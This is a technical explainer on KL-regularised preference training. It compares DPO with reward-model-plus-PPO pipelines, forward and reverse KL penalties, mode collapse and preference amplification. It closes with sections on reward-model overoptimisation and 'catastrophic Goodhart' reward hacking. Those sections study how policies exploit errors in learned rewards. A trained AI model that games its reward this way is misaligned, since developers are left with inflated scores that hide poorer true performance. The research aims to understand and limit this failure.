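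Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with a weight that is larger the more the implicit reward favours the rejected response. At the start π equals π0, so all implicit rewards are zero and each pair has a weight of 0.5. If the rejected response's implicit reward is later 2 points higher than the preferred one's, the weight is 0.88, and if it is 2 points lower, the weight is 0.12. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without these weights could cause the model's output to degenerate.

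Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function can be written as β · log(π/π0) after adding a term that depends only on the prompt, as long as π0 gives every response some probability and π can be any policy. For each reward function, exactly one such term works, the one that makes Z equal 1.

Rafailov et al. compared DPO with PPO on completing film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 training runs covering DPO, PPO and other methods, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Both methods aim at the same optimum, so PPO with the true reward must have fallen short because of imperfect optimisation. The models in the study had at most 6 billion parameters, so the result is limited evidence about much larger ones.

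### When DPO reaches the same policy

DPO and the two-stage method (fitting a reward model, then optimising a policy against it) produce exactly the same policy under demanding conditions. They must use the same comparisons, β and π0, and both must optimise perfectly. The comparisons must determine all the reward differences, because otherwise the two methods can fill in the missing ones differently. The policies that DPO can represent must also be exactly the Gibbs policies of the rewards that the reward model can represent.

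This list omits Bradley-Terry because the two methods agree even when people's preferences don't follow it, although the answer they agree on is then wrong. Both methods find π* if preferences follow Bradley-Terry and the data are unlimited.

The condition on the policies holds if the model can set the probability of every response to every prompt separately. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so changing one probability changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example of how bad the results can be.

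In their example, a good response has reward 2, the best response has 3 and a poor response has 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and starts out uniform. The probabilities of the good, best and poor responses are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so making the good response more likely makes the best one less likely. Nearly all the comparisons are between the good and poor responses, but enough include the best response to learn all three rewards.

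DPO mostly fits people's preference for the good response over the poor one. The true reward gap between them is 1 and the implicit gap is β · θ, so θ ends up near 1/β, which is 0.1 when β = 10. The probability of the good response rises to 37%, that of the best response falls from 33% to 30%, and the average reward drops from 2.000 to 1.968. The two-stage method learns all three rewards and then finds the θ that maximises J. This θ is about −0.05, which makes the best response more likely and raises the average reward to 2.017.

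The data in this example are unlimited and follow Bradley-Terry exactly, so neither noise nor a wrong preference model causes the problem. It arises because DPO weights its errors by how often each pair occurs in the data, whereas J depends on how often the policy produces each response. When no available policy fits all the pairs, this difference leads to a different policy. The two-stage method with a correct reward can't reduce the average reward below the starting policy's, because that policy is always available and its KL penalty is zero.

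The comparison can also favour DPO. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and compare the values of J that the two methods reach:

| Can the reward model represent r? | Can the policy represent π*? | Method with the higher J |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither: both reach π* |
| Yes | No | Two-stage, or a tie |
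| No | Yes | DPO, or a tie |
| No | No | Either; a tie if the two classes match exactly |

Shi and colleagues mention that InstructGPT paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. A reward model that small may be unable to represent some preferences that the policy could, which would favour DPO. However, their result compares what the models can represent, and parameter counts are only a rough guide to that.

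With limited data, the two-stage method can have an advantage even when both models are flexible enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task with d features, of which only k affect the reward. After n comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while a reward learner that searches for a small set of relevant features can achieve an error of order k · log(d)/n. With 1,000 features, of which 5 matter, these are 1,000/n and about 35/n, ignoring constants. The reward learner can exploit the fact that few features affect the reward, but DPO's parameterisation obscures this structure.

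*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) offers a related explanation for the success of two-stage training. It treats the reward model as a verifier and the policy as a generator, and observes that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. If the reward-model and policy classes match exactly, there are as many candidate verifiers as generators, so the number of candidates gives two-stage training no advantage. The paper hypothesises that the advantage appears when good verifiers are simple and simple functions take less data to learn. This is plausible for a reward such as politeness, but less so for judging a long mathematical argument.

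### Why the formula is not an algorithm

The formula for π* contains Z(x), a sum over every possible text, each with its own reward model score. Xiong and colleagues describe the exact calculation as intractable because the number of texts grows exponentially with their length.

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from π0, and estimating it by sampling is unreliable when rare responses dominate the average. With β = 0.05, the excellent story accounts for 99.8% of Z, although the reference model writes it only 5% of the time. Ten samples have a 60% chance of missing it, in which case the estimate of Z is at least 149 times too small.

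Knowing Z for the prompt is not enough to sample a response from the optimal policy. The model generates one token at a time, and the optimal probability of each token depends on the rewards of the responses it could lead to. That probability is proportional to the token's probability under π0 times the average of exp(r/β) over completions sampled from π0 after that token. Each of these averages is as hard to compute as Z.

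PPO avoids computing Z by adjusting the policy towards responses that score highly after the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues argue that subtracting β · log Z(x) from the reward would make these updates less noisy. PPO implementations instead use a learned estimate of future reward or a baseline from human-written answers. DPO doesn't need to compute Z, because Z cancels within each comparison and the network's probabilities automatically sum to one.

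Rejection sampling also draws exactly from π*, without computing Z. Like the editor in the Bayesian example, it draws a response from π0, accepts it with probability exp( (r(x,a) − R(x)) / β ), where R(x) is the highest possible reward for the prompt, and otherwise discards it and tries again. On average, the share accepted is Z(x) · exp(−R(x)/β). In the story example this is 9.7% at β = 0.2 and 5.0% at β = 0.05. It can't fall below 5%, because the excellent story makes up 5% of the drafts. The best response to a real prompt may be far rarer, in which case the share accepted can be much lower.

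Xiong and colleagues work out a case in which the best response has a reward 1 above the soft average, β · log Z(x), which was the threshold in the story example. With β = 0.1, the acceptance rate is e^(−10), which they give as about 0.00004. A single accepted response takes around 22,000 drafts, and a pair for comparison takes twice as many. With β = 0.02, the rate would be e^(−50), or about 2 in 10^22. A developer who can generate only a fixed number of drafts then has to accept responses that don't follow π*, and Xiong and colleagues warn that training on them can give worse results than ordinary DPO.

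Rejection sampling can approach the Gibbs policy for the desired β in steps, using a decreasing series of penalty weights that ends at β. At each step, it turns responses from the current model into approximate samples from the Gibbs policy for the next weight. The learned reward labels pairs of these samples, and DPO trains the next model on them. Because each model is close to the one before, rejection sampling discards far fewer responses than it would in a single step.

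For the gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the procedure uses eleven steps. The eleven acceptance rates still multiply to e^(−10), but a typical one is e^(−10/11), or 40%, so each step needs two or three drafts per accepted response. The saving depends on DPO training a good approximation at every step. If an intermediate model never produces some kind of response, later rejection sampling can't recover it, and smaller errors also carry over to the next step.

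Xiong and colleagues argue that the extra training adds effectively no work, because developers usually try several values of β anyway and the intermediate models provide them. This is true for a developer who is still searching for a good β, but one who already knew it would have to run ten additional rounds of sampling and training.

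## What the direction of the KL divergence decides

A developer could replace the standard reverse-KL penalty, KL(π‖π0), with the forward KL, KL(π0‖π). The best policy under either penalty can be the more concentrated of the two, depending on β, the rewards and the reference policy. The direction of the KL alone therefore doesn't determine which policy is more varied, though some researchers blame the reverse KL when a trained model loses its variety, because textbooks often call it "mode-seeking" and the forward KL "mass-covering". A mode is a peak of a distribution, such as one kind of good answer.

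### What each penalty charges for

Suppose a policy stops giving responses that make up half of π0's probability, and doubles the probability of all the others. Every response it still gives has a log-ratio of log 2, so the reverse KL is only 0.69 nats. If it instead drops 99% of π0's probability and multiplies the rest by 100, the reverse KL is log 100, or 4.6 nats. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalties in these two cases are 0.014 and 0.092 in reward. The forward KL is infinite in both cases, because it averages log(π0/π) over responses from π0, and this log-ratio is infinite for the dropped responses.

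Adding new responses has the opposite effect on the two divergences. If half of a policy's output is a response that π0 never gives, and the rest follows π0, the reverse KL is infinite, while the forward KL is 0.69 because every response from π0 has half its probability under π0.

Real language models give every text some probability, so divergences that would otherwise be infinite are large but finite. If training cuts a response's probability from 50% to one in a million and gives the difference to the only alternative, the reverse KL is 0.69 nats and the forward KL is 6.2 nats.

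### The best policy under forward KL

For a single prompt, the forward-KL objective is

Σ_a π(a|x) · r(x,a) − β · Σ_a π0(a|x) · log( π0(a|x) / π(a|x) ).

The probabilities must add up to one, which calls for a Lagrange multiplier λ. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a|x) equal to λ gives r(x,a) + β · π0(a|x)/π(a|x) = λ, and therefore

π(a|x) = β · π0(a|x) / ( λ − r(x,a) ).

If π0 gives every response some probability, λ must be larger than every reward to keep the probabilities positive. Their sum falls as λ rises, so exactly one value of λ makes them add up to one. The objective is concave, so this policy maximizes it. There is usually no simple formula for λ, but multiplying out and summing over responses shows that it equals the policy's average reward plus β.

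In the example of the dull, decent and excellent bear stories, π0 gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. With β = 0.2, λ comes to about 1.014. The best policies under the two penalties are:

| β | Reverse KL: dull, decent, excellent | Forward KL: dull, decent, excellent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59, 0.31, 0.09 | 0.57, 0.31, 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.13, 0.35, 0.52 | 0.17, 0.12, 0.71 |
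| 0.05 | 0.000002, 0.002, 0.998 | 0.04, 0.03, 0.93 |

At β = 0.2, forward KL produces a more concentrated policy than reverse KL, even though it is usually described as mass-covering. This remains true when the two policies are matched on average reward, a useful check because the same β could mean different strengths under the two penalties. Reverse KL with β = 0.172 has the same average reward as forward KL with β = 0.2, about 0.81, and gives probabilities of 0.08, 0.30 and 0.62.

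At β = 0.05, reverse KL gives a more concentrated policy than forward KL. As β shrinks, forward KL reduces the probabilities of the weaker stories roughly in proportion to β, while reverse KL reduces them exponentially in 1/β. Forward KL preserves a long tail that includes poor responses, rather than an even spread over good ones.

Forward KL can also favour text that π0 never produces. If we add a fourth story with a reward of 1.2 and a reference probability of zero, reverse KL excludes it at any β. Under forward KL with β = 0.2, λ rises to 1.2, the three old stories share 27% of the probability, and the new one gets the other 73%. That would be good if the reward were right, but a reward model's training data would contain nothing like this story.

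### Does reverse KL cause mode collapse?

The textbook labels, "mode-seeking" for reverse KL and "mass-covering" for forward KL, come from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. If the target has two peaks and the approximation is a single bell curve, minimising reverse KL places the curve on one peak, and minimising forward KL stretches it over both. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this contrast depends on the approximation being too simple. A flexible enough approximation can match both peaks under either divergence.

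Under the standard reverse-KL penalty, a flexible policy with perfect optimisation reaches the Gibbs policy π*, so any lack of variety must already be in π*. Maximising J also minimises the reverse KL to π*. The objective with a forward-KL penalty has no comparable interpretation, because GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, for general rewards, its gradient is not the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. The intuition that forward KL is "mass-covering" therefore doesn't carry over to this objective.

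They then use the ratio of two responses' probabilities under π* to work out when π* produces varied responses. With the reverse-KL penalty, if π0 gives two responses equal probability, a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the better one e^100 times as likely, a factor of more than 10^43. Equally rewarded responses keep their reference odds under both the forward and reverse penalties, so lowering β can't make an unusual correct solution to a maths problem more likely relative to a common one.

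When one response has the higher reward and the other is likelier under π0, they become equally probable at a single value of β, the reward gap divided by the gap in their log-probabilities under π0. GX-Chen and colleagues ran a simulation with 100 possible responses and two reward peaks. One peak had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the other had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The formula gives 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132, and the trained policy switched its preference between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, they conclude that forward-KL and reverse-KL penalties both tend to concentrate probability on one high-reward region in common settings.

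Other papers interpret the Gibbs formula more favourably. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* credits the penalty with avoiding mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) also concludes that KL regularisation prevents collapse, because every response keeps a nonzero probability. But that probability can be so small that a response almost never appears. At β = 0.05, the dull story would appear less than once in 500,000 attempts.

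In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Sinha, Elango and Liu argue that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, while the KL penalty opposes it. They divide each reward by the current probability of its outcome, which leads to probabilities proportional to the rewards. For the three stories, these are 0.11, 0.33 and 0.56. Doubling all the rewards would leave these probabilities unchanged, but adding a constant would change them. This is awkward for rewards learned from comparisons, which determine only the differences between rewards.

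### Collapse in experiments

GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model to pick 1 or 2 at random, and gave either answer a reward of 1 if it was correctly formatted. After ordinary KL-regularised training, the model produced only one of the two numbers in all but one run. In most runs that number was 1, which was more likely under the starting model.

Their theory explains only part of this result. With equal rewards, π* keeps the reference odds, so it would not eliminate the number 2 unless the starting model hardly ever produced it. Nor would it favour 2, as the remaining collapsed runs apparently did. The optimisation itself must have contributed. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes this kind of failure in GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, to the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL, because training reinforces the first high-reward solution it finds.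 That explanation is about how training proceeds, so it can be true even if GX-Chen and colleagues are right about the end point.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy, mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), that changes the reward. The developer sets a reward threshold for good responses, and the anchor z is the good response that is most likely under π0. Every good response a then receives the reward r(z) + β · log( π0(z)/π0(a) ). The log term cancels π0(a) in the Gibbs formula, so with β = 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5, the decent and excellent stories each get a probability of 0.42.

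This works well for answers that are either right or wrong. When quality is graded, it discards differences above the threshold, and a nonsensical text that the reward model scores above the threshold becomes as likely as the anchor.

With MARA, many runs of the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The results on open-ended questions were less clear. The starting model averaged 4.01 functionally distinct answers, compared with 3.96 after ordinary GRPO training, 4.14 with MARA and the reverse penalty, and 4.62 with MARA and the forward penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, so GRPO caused no measurable loss of diversity by this measure. An index of diversity in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193 under GRPO, and MARA did not restore it.

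In GX-Chen and colleagues' drug-design experiment, MARA found 6,834 unique high-reward molecules and the standard method found 6,569, a gain of 4%. With a stricter reward threshold, the counts were 1,796 and 1,614. Sinha and colleagues report a much larger gain, from 418 to 1,580, on a task of the same name with the same threshold. Their baseline found only about a quarter as many molecules as GX-Chen and colleagues' baseline, so much of the difference between the two gains may come from the baselines.

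### How a small majority becomes a large one

The Gibbs formula also exaggerates majorities. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first of two responses, which means a reward gap of log 1.5, and π0 gives them equal probability. The odds under the best policy are then

π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) = 1.5^(1/β).

At β = 1 the policy reproduces the 60/40 split. At β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the split becomes 98/2. At β = 0.02 the less popular response appears about once in 640 million samples. Even a 51/49 split becomes 88/12 with the same β.

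Forward KL amplifies the majority less. Under the same conditions it gives 89/11 at β = 0.1 and 98/2 at β = 0.02.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case, in which a model virtually ignores minority preferences, "preference collapse". Preference collapse can happen even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. The paper also shows that the reference policy adds its own bias. If π0 produces the first response nine times as often as the second, and people prefer the first by 60/40, the best policy at β = 1 favors the first by 13.5 to 1, or about 93/7.

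Changing the divergence doesn't remove this bias. Forward and reverse KL are both f-divergences, which average f(π/π0) over responses from π0 for some convex function f. If f is smooth and strictly convex, the best policy multiplies the reference probabilities of two equally rewarded responses by the same factor whenever it gives both positive probability, so their odds stay the same as under π0.

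Xiao and colleagues looked for a regulariser that would reproduce people's preferences exactly. Write p for the policy's probability of a response, and suppose the objective adds a term R(p) to its reward. At the maximum, r + R(p) + p · R′(p) has the same value for every response. Matching people's preferences requires p to be proportional to e^r, so r must equal log p plus a constant. Substituting this and integrating gives

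R(p) = −log p + C1 + C2/p.

The constants don't affect which policy is best, because the C2 term has the same average for every policy. That leaves the entropy, which has a weight of exactly 1 and doesn't involve a reference policy.

Without π0, only the reward term in the objective favours readable text. Most possible texts are nonsense, and even if each has a tiny probability, their combined probability can exceed that of the sensible ones. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity (a measure of how unlikely text is under a language model) was 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. Ziegler and colleagues' model with only an entropy bonus had failed in much the same way.

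Xiao and colleagues therefore added a heavy penalty for text outside a set of meaningful responses, and aimed to match preferences only within the set. They measured success by the KL divergence between the trained policy and the preferences implied by the reward model. This divergence fell from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B. These are clear improvements on the measure the method targets, but neither model is close to an exact match.

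### Is matching people's preferences the right goal?

Xiao and colleagues require the model to match labellers' preferences only for prompts where the response depends on opinion or taste. If 60% of labellers recognise the right answer to a sum, a model that matched them would be wrong 40% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model represents labellers' mistakes and real differences in taste in the same way.

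Even for matters of taste, matching can be a poor goal for a chatbot. Each user typically sees one response, so a model that samples opinions in the right proportions gives some users the majority view and others the minority view. An answer that describes both views might serve everyone better.

Matching also applies to individual texts rather than to the opinions they express. For the prompt "Please suggest a drink", suppose there are ten ways to suggest coffee and one way to suggest tea, all with equal rewards. The matching policy suggests coffee with probability 10/11, even though people are indifferent between any two of the answers.

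The case for matching is strongest when someone uses a model to estimate what a population wants. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where the difference between a 90/10 split and a 20/80 split matters a great deal. For other uses, rejecting exact matching doesn't make 98/2 a good target. Developers choose β mainly to limit over-optimisation and keep text coherent, so the amount of amplification is a side effect.

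### How much data forward KL needs

The direction of the penalty also affects learning. For reverse KL, Zhao and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed can grow like 1/ε as the target gap ε shrinks. The earlier guarantee for forward KL required a number of samples that grew like 1/ε². *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) improved this to 1/ε, with the gap measured by the forward-KL objective.

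GX-Chen and colleagues note that some implementations of GRPO intended to penalise reverse KL may have penalised forward KL instead.

The theorem concerns a fixed dataset of prompts, responses written by π0 and noisy ratings, so it doesn't directly cover comparisons. It assumes that average rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there are finitely many prompts and responses, and that π0 gives every response some probability. Let C be the largest factor by which the best policy raises a response's probability above its value under π0. If the reward of each prompt-response pair is unrelated to the others, the number of samples that suffices for small ε is of order

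C² · S · A / (β · ε),

where S is the number of prompts, A is the number of responses, and the formula omits logarithmic factors. The paper also proves that some problems require at least S · A / (β · ε) samples, up to a constant. The dependence on ε and β is therefore the best possible, but nobody knows whether C² is necessary.

No dataset could cover all possible texts, so a second theorem assumes that the true reward belongs to a known class of functions. It replaces C² · S · A with C · D² · log N, where N measures the size of the class and D² measures how well the data determine the rewards of the best policy's responses. The 1/ε rate remains, although there is no matching lower bound for this setting.

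Both theorems rely on an estimate r̂ that, with high probability, never exceeds the true reward. For such an estimate, the gap for each prompt is at most

(2/β) · E_{a∼π0}[ ( π(a|x)/π0(a|x) )² · ( r(x,a) − r̂(x,a) )² ],

where π is the best policy under forward KL. The squared error of an average falls like 1/n with n samples, so the gap does too. The squared ratio is the source of C² in the first theorem.

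C can be much larger under forward KL than under reverse KL. Suppose there are only two responses, one with a reward of 1 and a reference probability of one in a million, and the other with a reward of 0. With β = 0.2, forward KL gives the better response a probability of 0.8, so C is about 800,000. Reverse KL gives it a probability of about 0.00015, so C is about 148. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) notes that with rewards between 0 and 1, C cannot exceed e^(1/β) under reverse KL.

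A dataset of 10,000 responses would probably not contain the better one. Leaving the policy at π0 would then be suboptimal by about 0.48 in the forward-KL objective, but by only 0.00003 in J. Data requirements can therefore differ greatly even when the 1/ε rate is the same.

The fast rate also disappears when the penalty is too weak. Zhao, Ji and colleagues show that with two responses, the worst-case gap after n samples is at least of order 1/(βn) or 1/√n, whichever is smaller. When β is small, 1/√n is the smaller term, and the number of samples needed for a gap of ε grows like 1/ε² again. Reverse KL has a similar transition.

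Whether other f-divergences also allow a 1/ε rate depends on the curvature of f. *Towards a Sharp Analysis* proves the rate for strongly convex functions, whose curvature stays above a positive constant, as with the chi-squared divergence. Forward KL corresponds to f(t) = −log t, whose curvature, 1/t², approaches zero as t grows, so it required a separate proof. That proof uses a special property of the logarithm and, as Zhao, Ji and colleagues explain, may not work for every strictly convex f. It also doesn't apply to online methods that deliberately overestimate uncertain rewards, because it requires r̂ to stay below the true reward.

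## What the penalty does when the learned reward is wrong

Training uses the learned reward r̂, so perfect optimisation produces the Gibbs policy for r̂ instead of the one for the true reward r. Write Δ(x,a) = r̂(x,a) − r(x,a) for the error on one response. The odds between two responses under the learned policy π̂ are then

π̂(a|x) / π̂(b|x) = π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) · exp( (Δ(x,a) − Δ(x,b)) / β ).

A reward error that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels out. But if the reward model overrates one response by 0.5 and scores the others correctly, that response's odds rise by a factor of e^5, or about 148, at β = 0.1. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the factor is e^25, or about 72 billion.

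*GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, uses the odds formula to trace reward hacking to pairs that the learned reward ranks in the wrong order. But a learned reward that ranks a pair correctly can still distort the odds by exaggerating the gap. If π0 gives two responses the same probability and their true rewards differ by 0.1, the odds at β = 0.1 should be about 2.7 to 1. If r̂ makes the difference 0.6, they become about 400 to 1.

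### Why the penalty limits errors but doesn't correct them

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the penalty is meant to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. The penalty makes this harder when the overrated text is rare under the reference policy. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to near certainty adds 13.8 nats of KL divergence, which is a penalty of 1.38 in reward at β = 0.1. A nonsense response that rare can get most of the probability only if its r̂ is about 1.4 above the soft average of the other responses. At β = 0.02, a lead of 0.28 is enough.

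The penalty depends only on π and π0, so it can't distinguish a good response from an overrated one. If two responses to the same prompt have the same r̂ and the same probability under π0, they get the same probability under π̂, even if r̂ is accurate for one and too high for the other.

The penalty also does little when the reward model overrates text that π0 already writes often. For the dull, decent and excellent bear stories with β = 0.2, suppose the reward model overrates the dull story by 0.5. The learned policy then writes the dull story with probability 0.65 instead of 0.13, and the average true reward is 0.42 instead of 0.75. The policy's KL divergence from π0 is only 0.17 nats, compared with 1.11 for the policy learned from the correct reward. A small KL divergence is therefore not evidence that the learned reward is right.

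Suppose r̂ is never wrong by more than e. Then replacing r with r̂ changes each policy's value by at most e, so for any β, the policy that is best under r̂ falls short of the best J by at most 2e. But comparisons between responses from π0 can only show that r̂ is accurate on average over such responses. It may still be badly wrong on a response that isn't in the data.

### Overoptimisation curves

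Measuring a policy's true reward throughout training would require new human judgements at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by replacing the humans with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and used the gold model to score the results.

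The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score generally kept rising. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and fitted two curves:

Reinforcement learning: gold gain = d · (A − B · log d)

Best-of-n sampling: gold gain = d · (A − B · d)

A and B are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence is about log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the second formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000, where the KL divergence is 10 nats.

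The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(A/B − 1), where the gold gain is B · d. The gain falls to zero when the KL divergence reaches e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller B and roughly the same A, which moves the peak to a much higher KL divergence. For example, if A = 1, reducing B from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats and raises the gain there from 1.8 to 3.1.

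Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty weight and found that the gold score depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached. A penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping early would. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Every run also used PPO, which itself restrains each update.

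This is compatible with Ouyang and colleagues' finding that people rated the output poorly when the model was trained without a penalty. Training with a penalty can work much better than training far past the peak without one, and still work no better than stopping at the right time.

Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same reinforcement-learning curve to DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

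### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons improved the gold score, but they couldn't find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response is relevant to a new prompt with probability p. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that no policy can gain more than

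σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The K term applies even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. For any positive number t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2, and choosing t to minimize this bound gives σ√(2K). The other term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of that many normal draws is about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean.

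The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If p = 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the useful budget from 8.7 to 13.3 nats but raises the largest possible gain by only 24%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, log M explained 99.0% and √M explained 80.3%. The results clearly support slow growth, but for this proxy they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. For the larger proxies with noise-free labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better.

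The experiments tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of the reference model's samples by exp(r̂/β), but did not train any policies. The theory also doesn't explain why the gold score falls. The proxy in its construction is the exact expected reward given the data, so optimising it further doesn't help, but it doesn't lower the gold score either.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) proposes replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared norm of the policy gradient. This steers training away from sharp peaks in the learned reward, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot. If the true reward varies smoothly, such peaks must be errors. Models trained this way won more GPT-judged comparisons than models trained with a KL penalty.

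Ackermann and colleagues' proof assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy, neither of which applies to text generation, and they acknowledge that it doesn't rule out broad regions where the reward is wrong. They also note that some recent work, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, has dropped the KL penalty for rule-based rewards. A rule that checks a final answer is less likely to be wrong than a learned reward, but they found that policies can still focus too much on the format the rule requires.

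### Why the true reward falls

Random noise in the reward model is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose that among responses from π0 the error Δ is statistically independent of the true reward. The Gibbs weight splits into two factors:

exp(r̂/β) = exp(r/β) · exp(Δ/β).

The second factor carries no information about r, so as long as the averages involved are finite, the average true reward at a given β is the same as it would be with no error. The error only increases the KL divergence. If r and Δ are both normal with variance 1, then at β = 1 the average true reward rises by 1 with or without the error, but the error raises the KL divergence from 0.5 to 1 nat.

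The average true reward therefore keeps rising as β shrinks. Gao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for normal noise. They attribute most of the fall in true reward to policies producing text unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length has stopped helping.

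### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the result also depends on how often extreme errors occur. Let q be the probability that a response from π0 has a learned reward above t. The learned reward is heavy-tailed if q shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, meaning that e^(kt) · q goes to infinity for every positive k. They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target and any positive KL limit, some policy within the limit has an average learned reward above the target.

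The proof constructs such a policy. It moves a small probability s onto the responses with learned reward above t, keeping their relative odds, and leaves the relative odds of all other responses unchanged. The average learned reward rises by roughly s · t or more, and the KL divergence is approximately

s · log(s/q).

Suppose the learned reward has a power-law tail, so that the reference policy gives probability q = t^(−3) to responses with reward at least t. If the trained policy gives these responses probability s = 10/t, they contribute at least s · t = 10 to its expected reward. At t = 1,000, s is 1% and the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, s is one in 100,000 and the KL divergence is about 0.0003 nats. If s shrinks a little more slowly, like t^(−0.8), then s · t grows without limit while the KL divergence still goes to zero.

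The true reward may not improve at all. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from π0 has about the same average true reward as π0, or a lower one. All of the gain in learned reward then comes from rare responses where the learned reward has an enormous error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

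Heavy tails also make the partition function Z, the average of exp(r̂/β), infinite at every β. The objective then has no maximum and no Gibbs policy exists, however strong the penalty. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that these bad policies exist, and that the policy reached depends on how training proceeds.

The construction fails for light tails. If q = e^(−t), moving a probability of 10/t into the tail adds about 10 nats of KL divergence, however large t is. More generally, when the tails are light, limiting the KL divergence also limits the average learned reward. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward is unbounded, the best policy's average true reward goes to infinity as β goes to zero.

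That favourable result only weakly supports the penalty as a safeguard, because the true reward is highest when the penalty is weakest. When errors are heavy-tailed, no penalty is strong enough. The penalty can help when errors are light-tailed but depend on the quality of the response. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the reward model is unbiased but makes errors only on mediocre responses. Nearly all the highest-scoring responses are then mediocre with large errors, so selecting for a higher score doesn't make the true reward grow without limit.

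### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and used the Starling model to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

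Random samples give little information about the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, yet its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. This is nothing like the theorem's large reward gains at a small KL divergence, but the search covered only a tiny part of the space of possible texts, and light-tailed rewards don't strictly prove that the errors are light-tailed.

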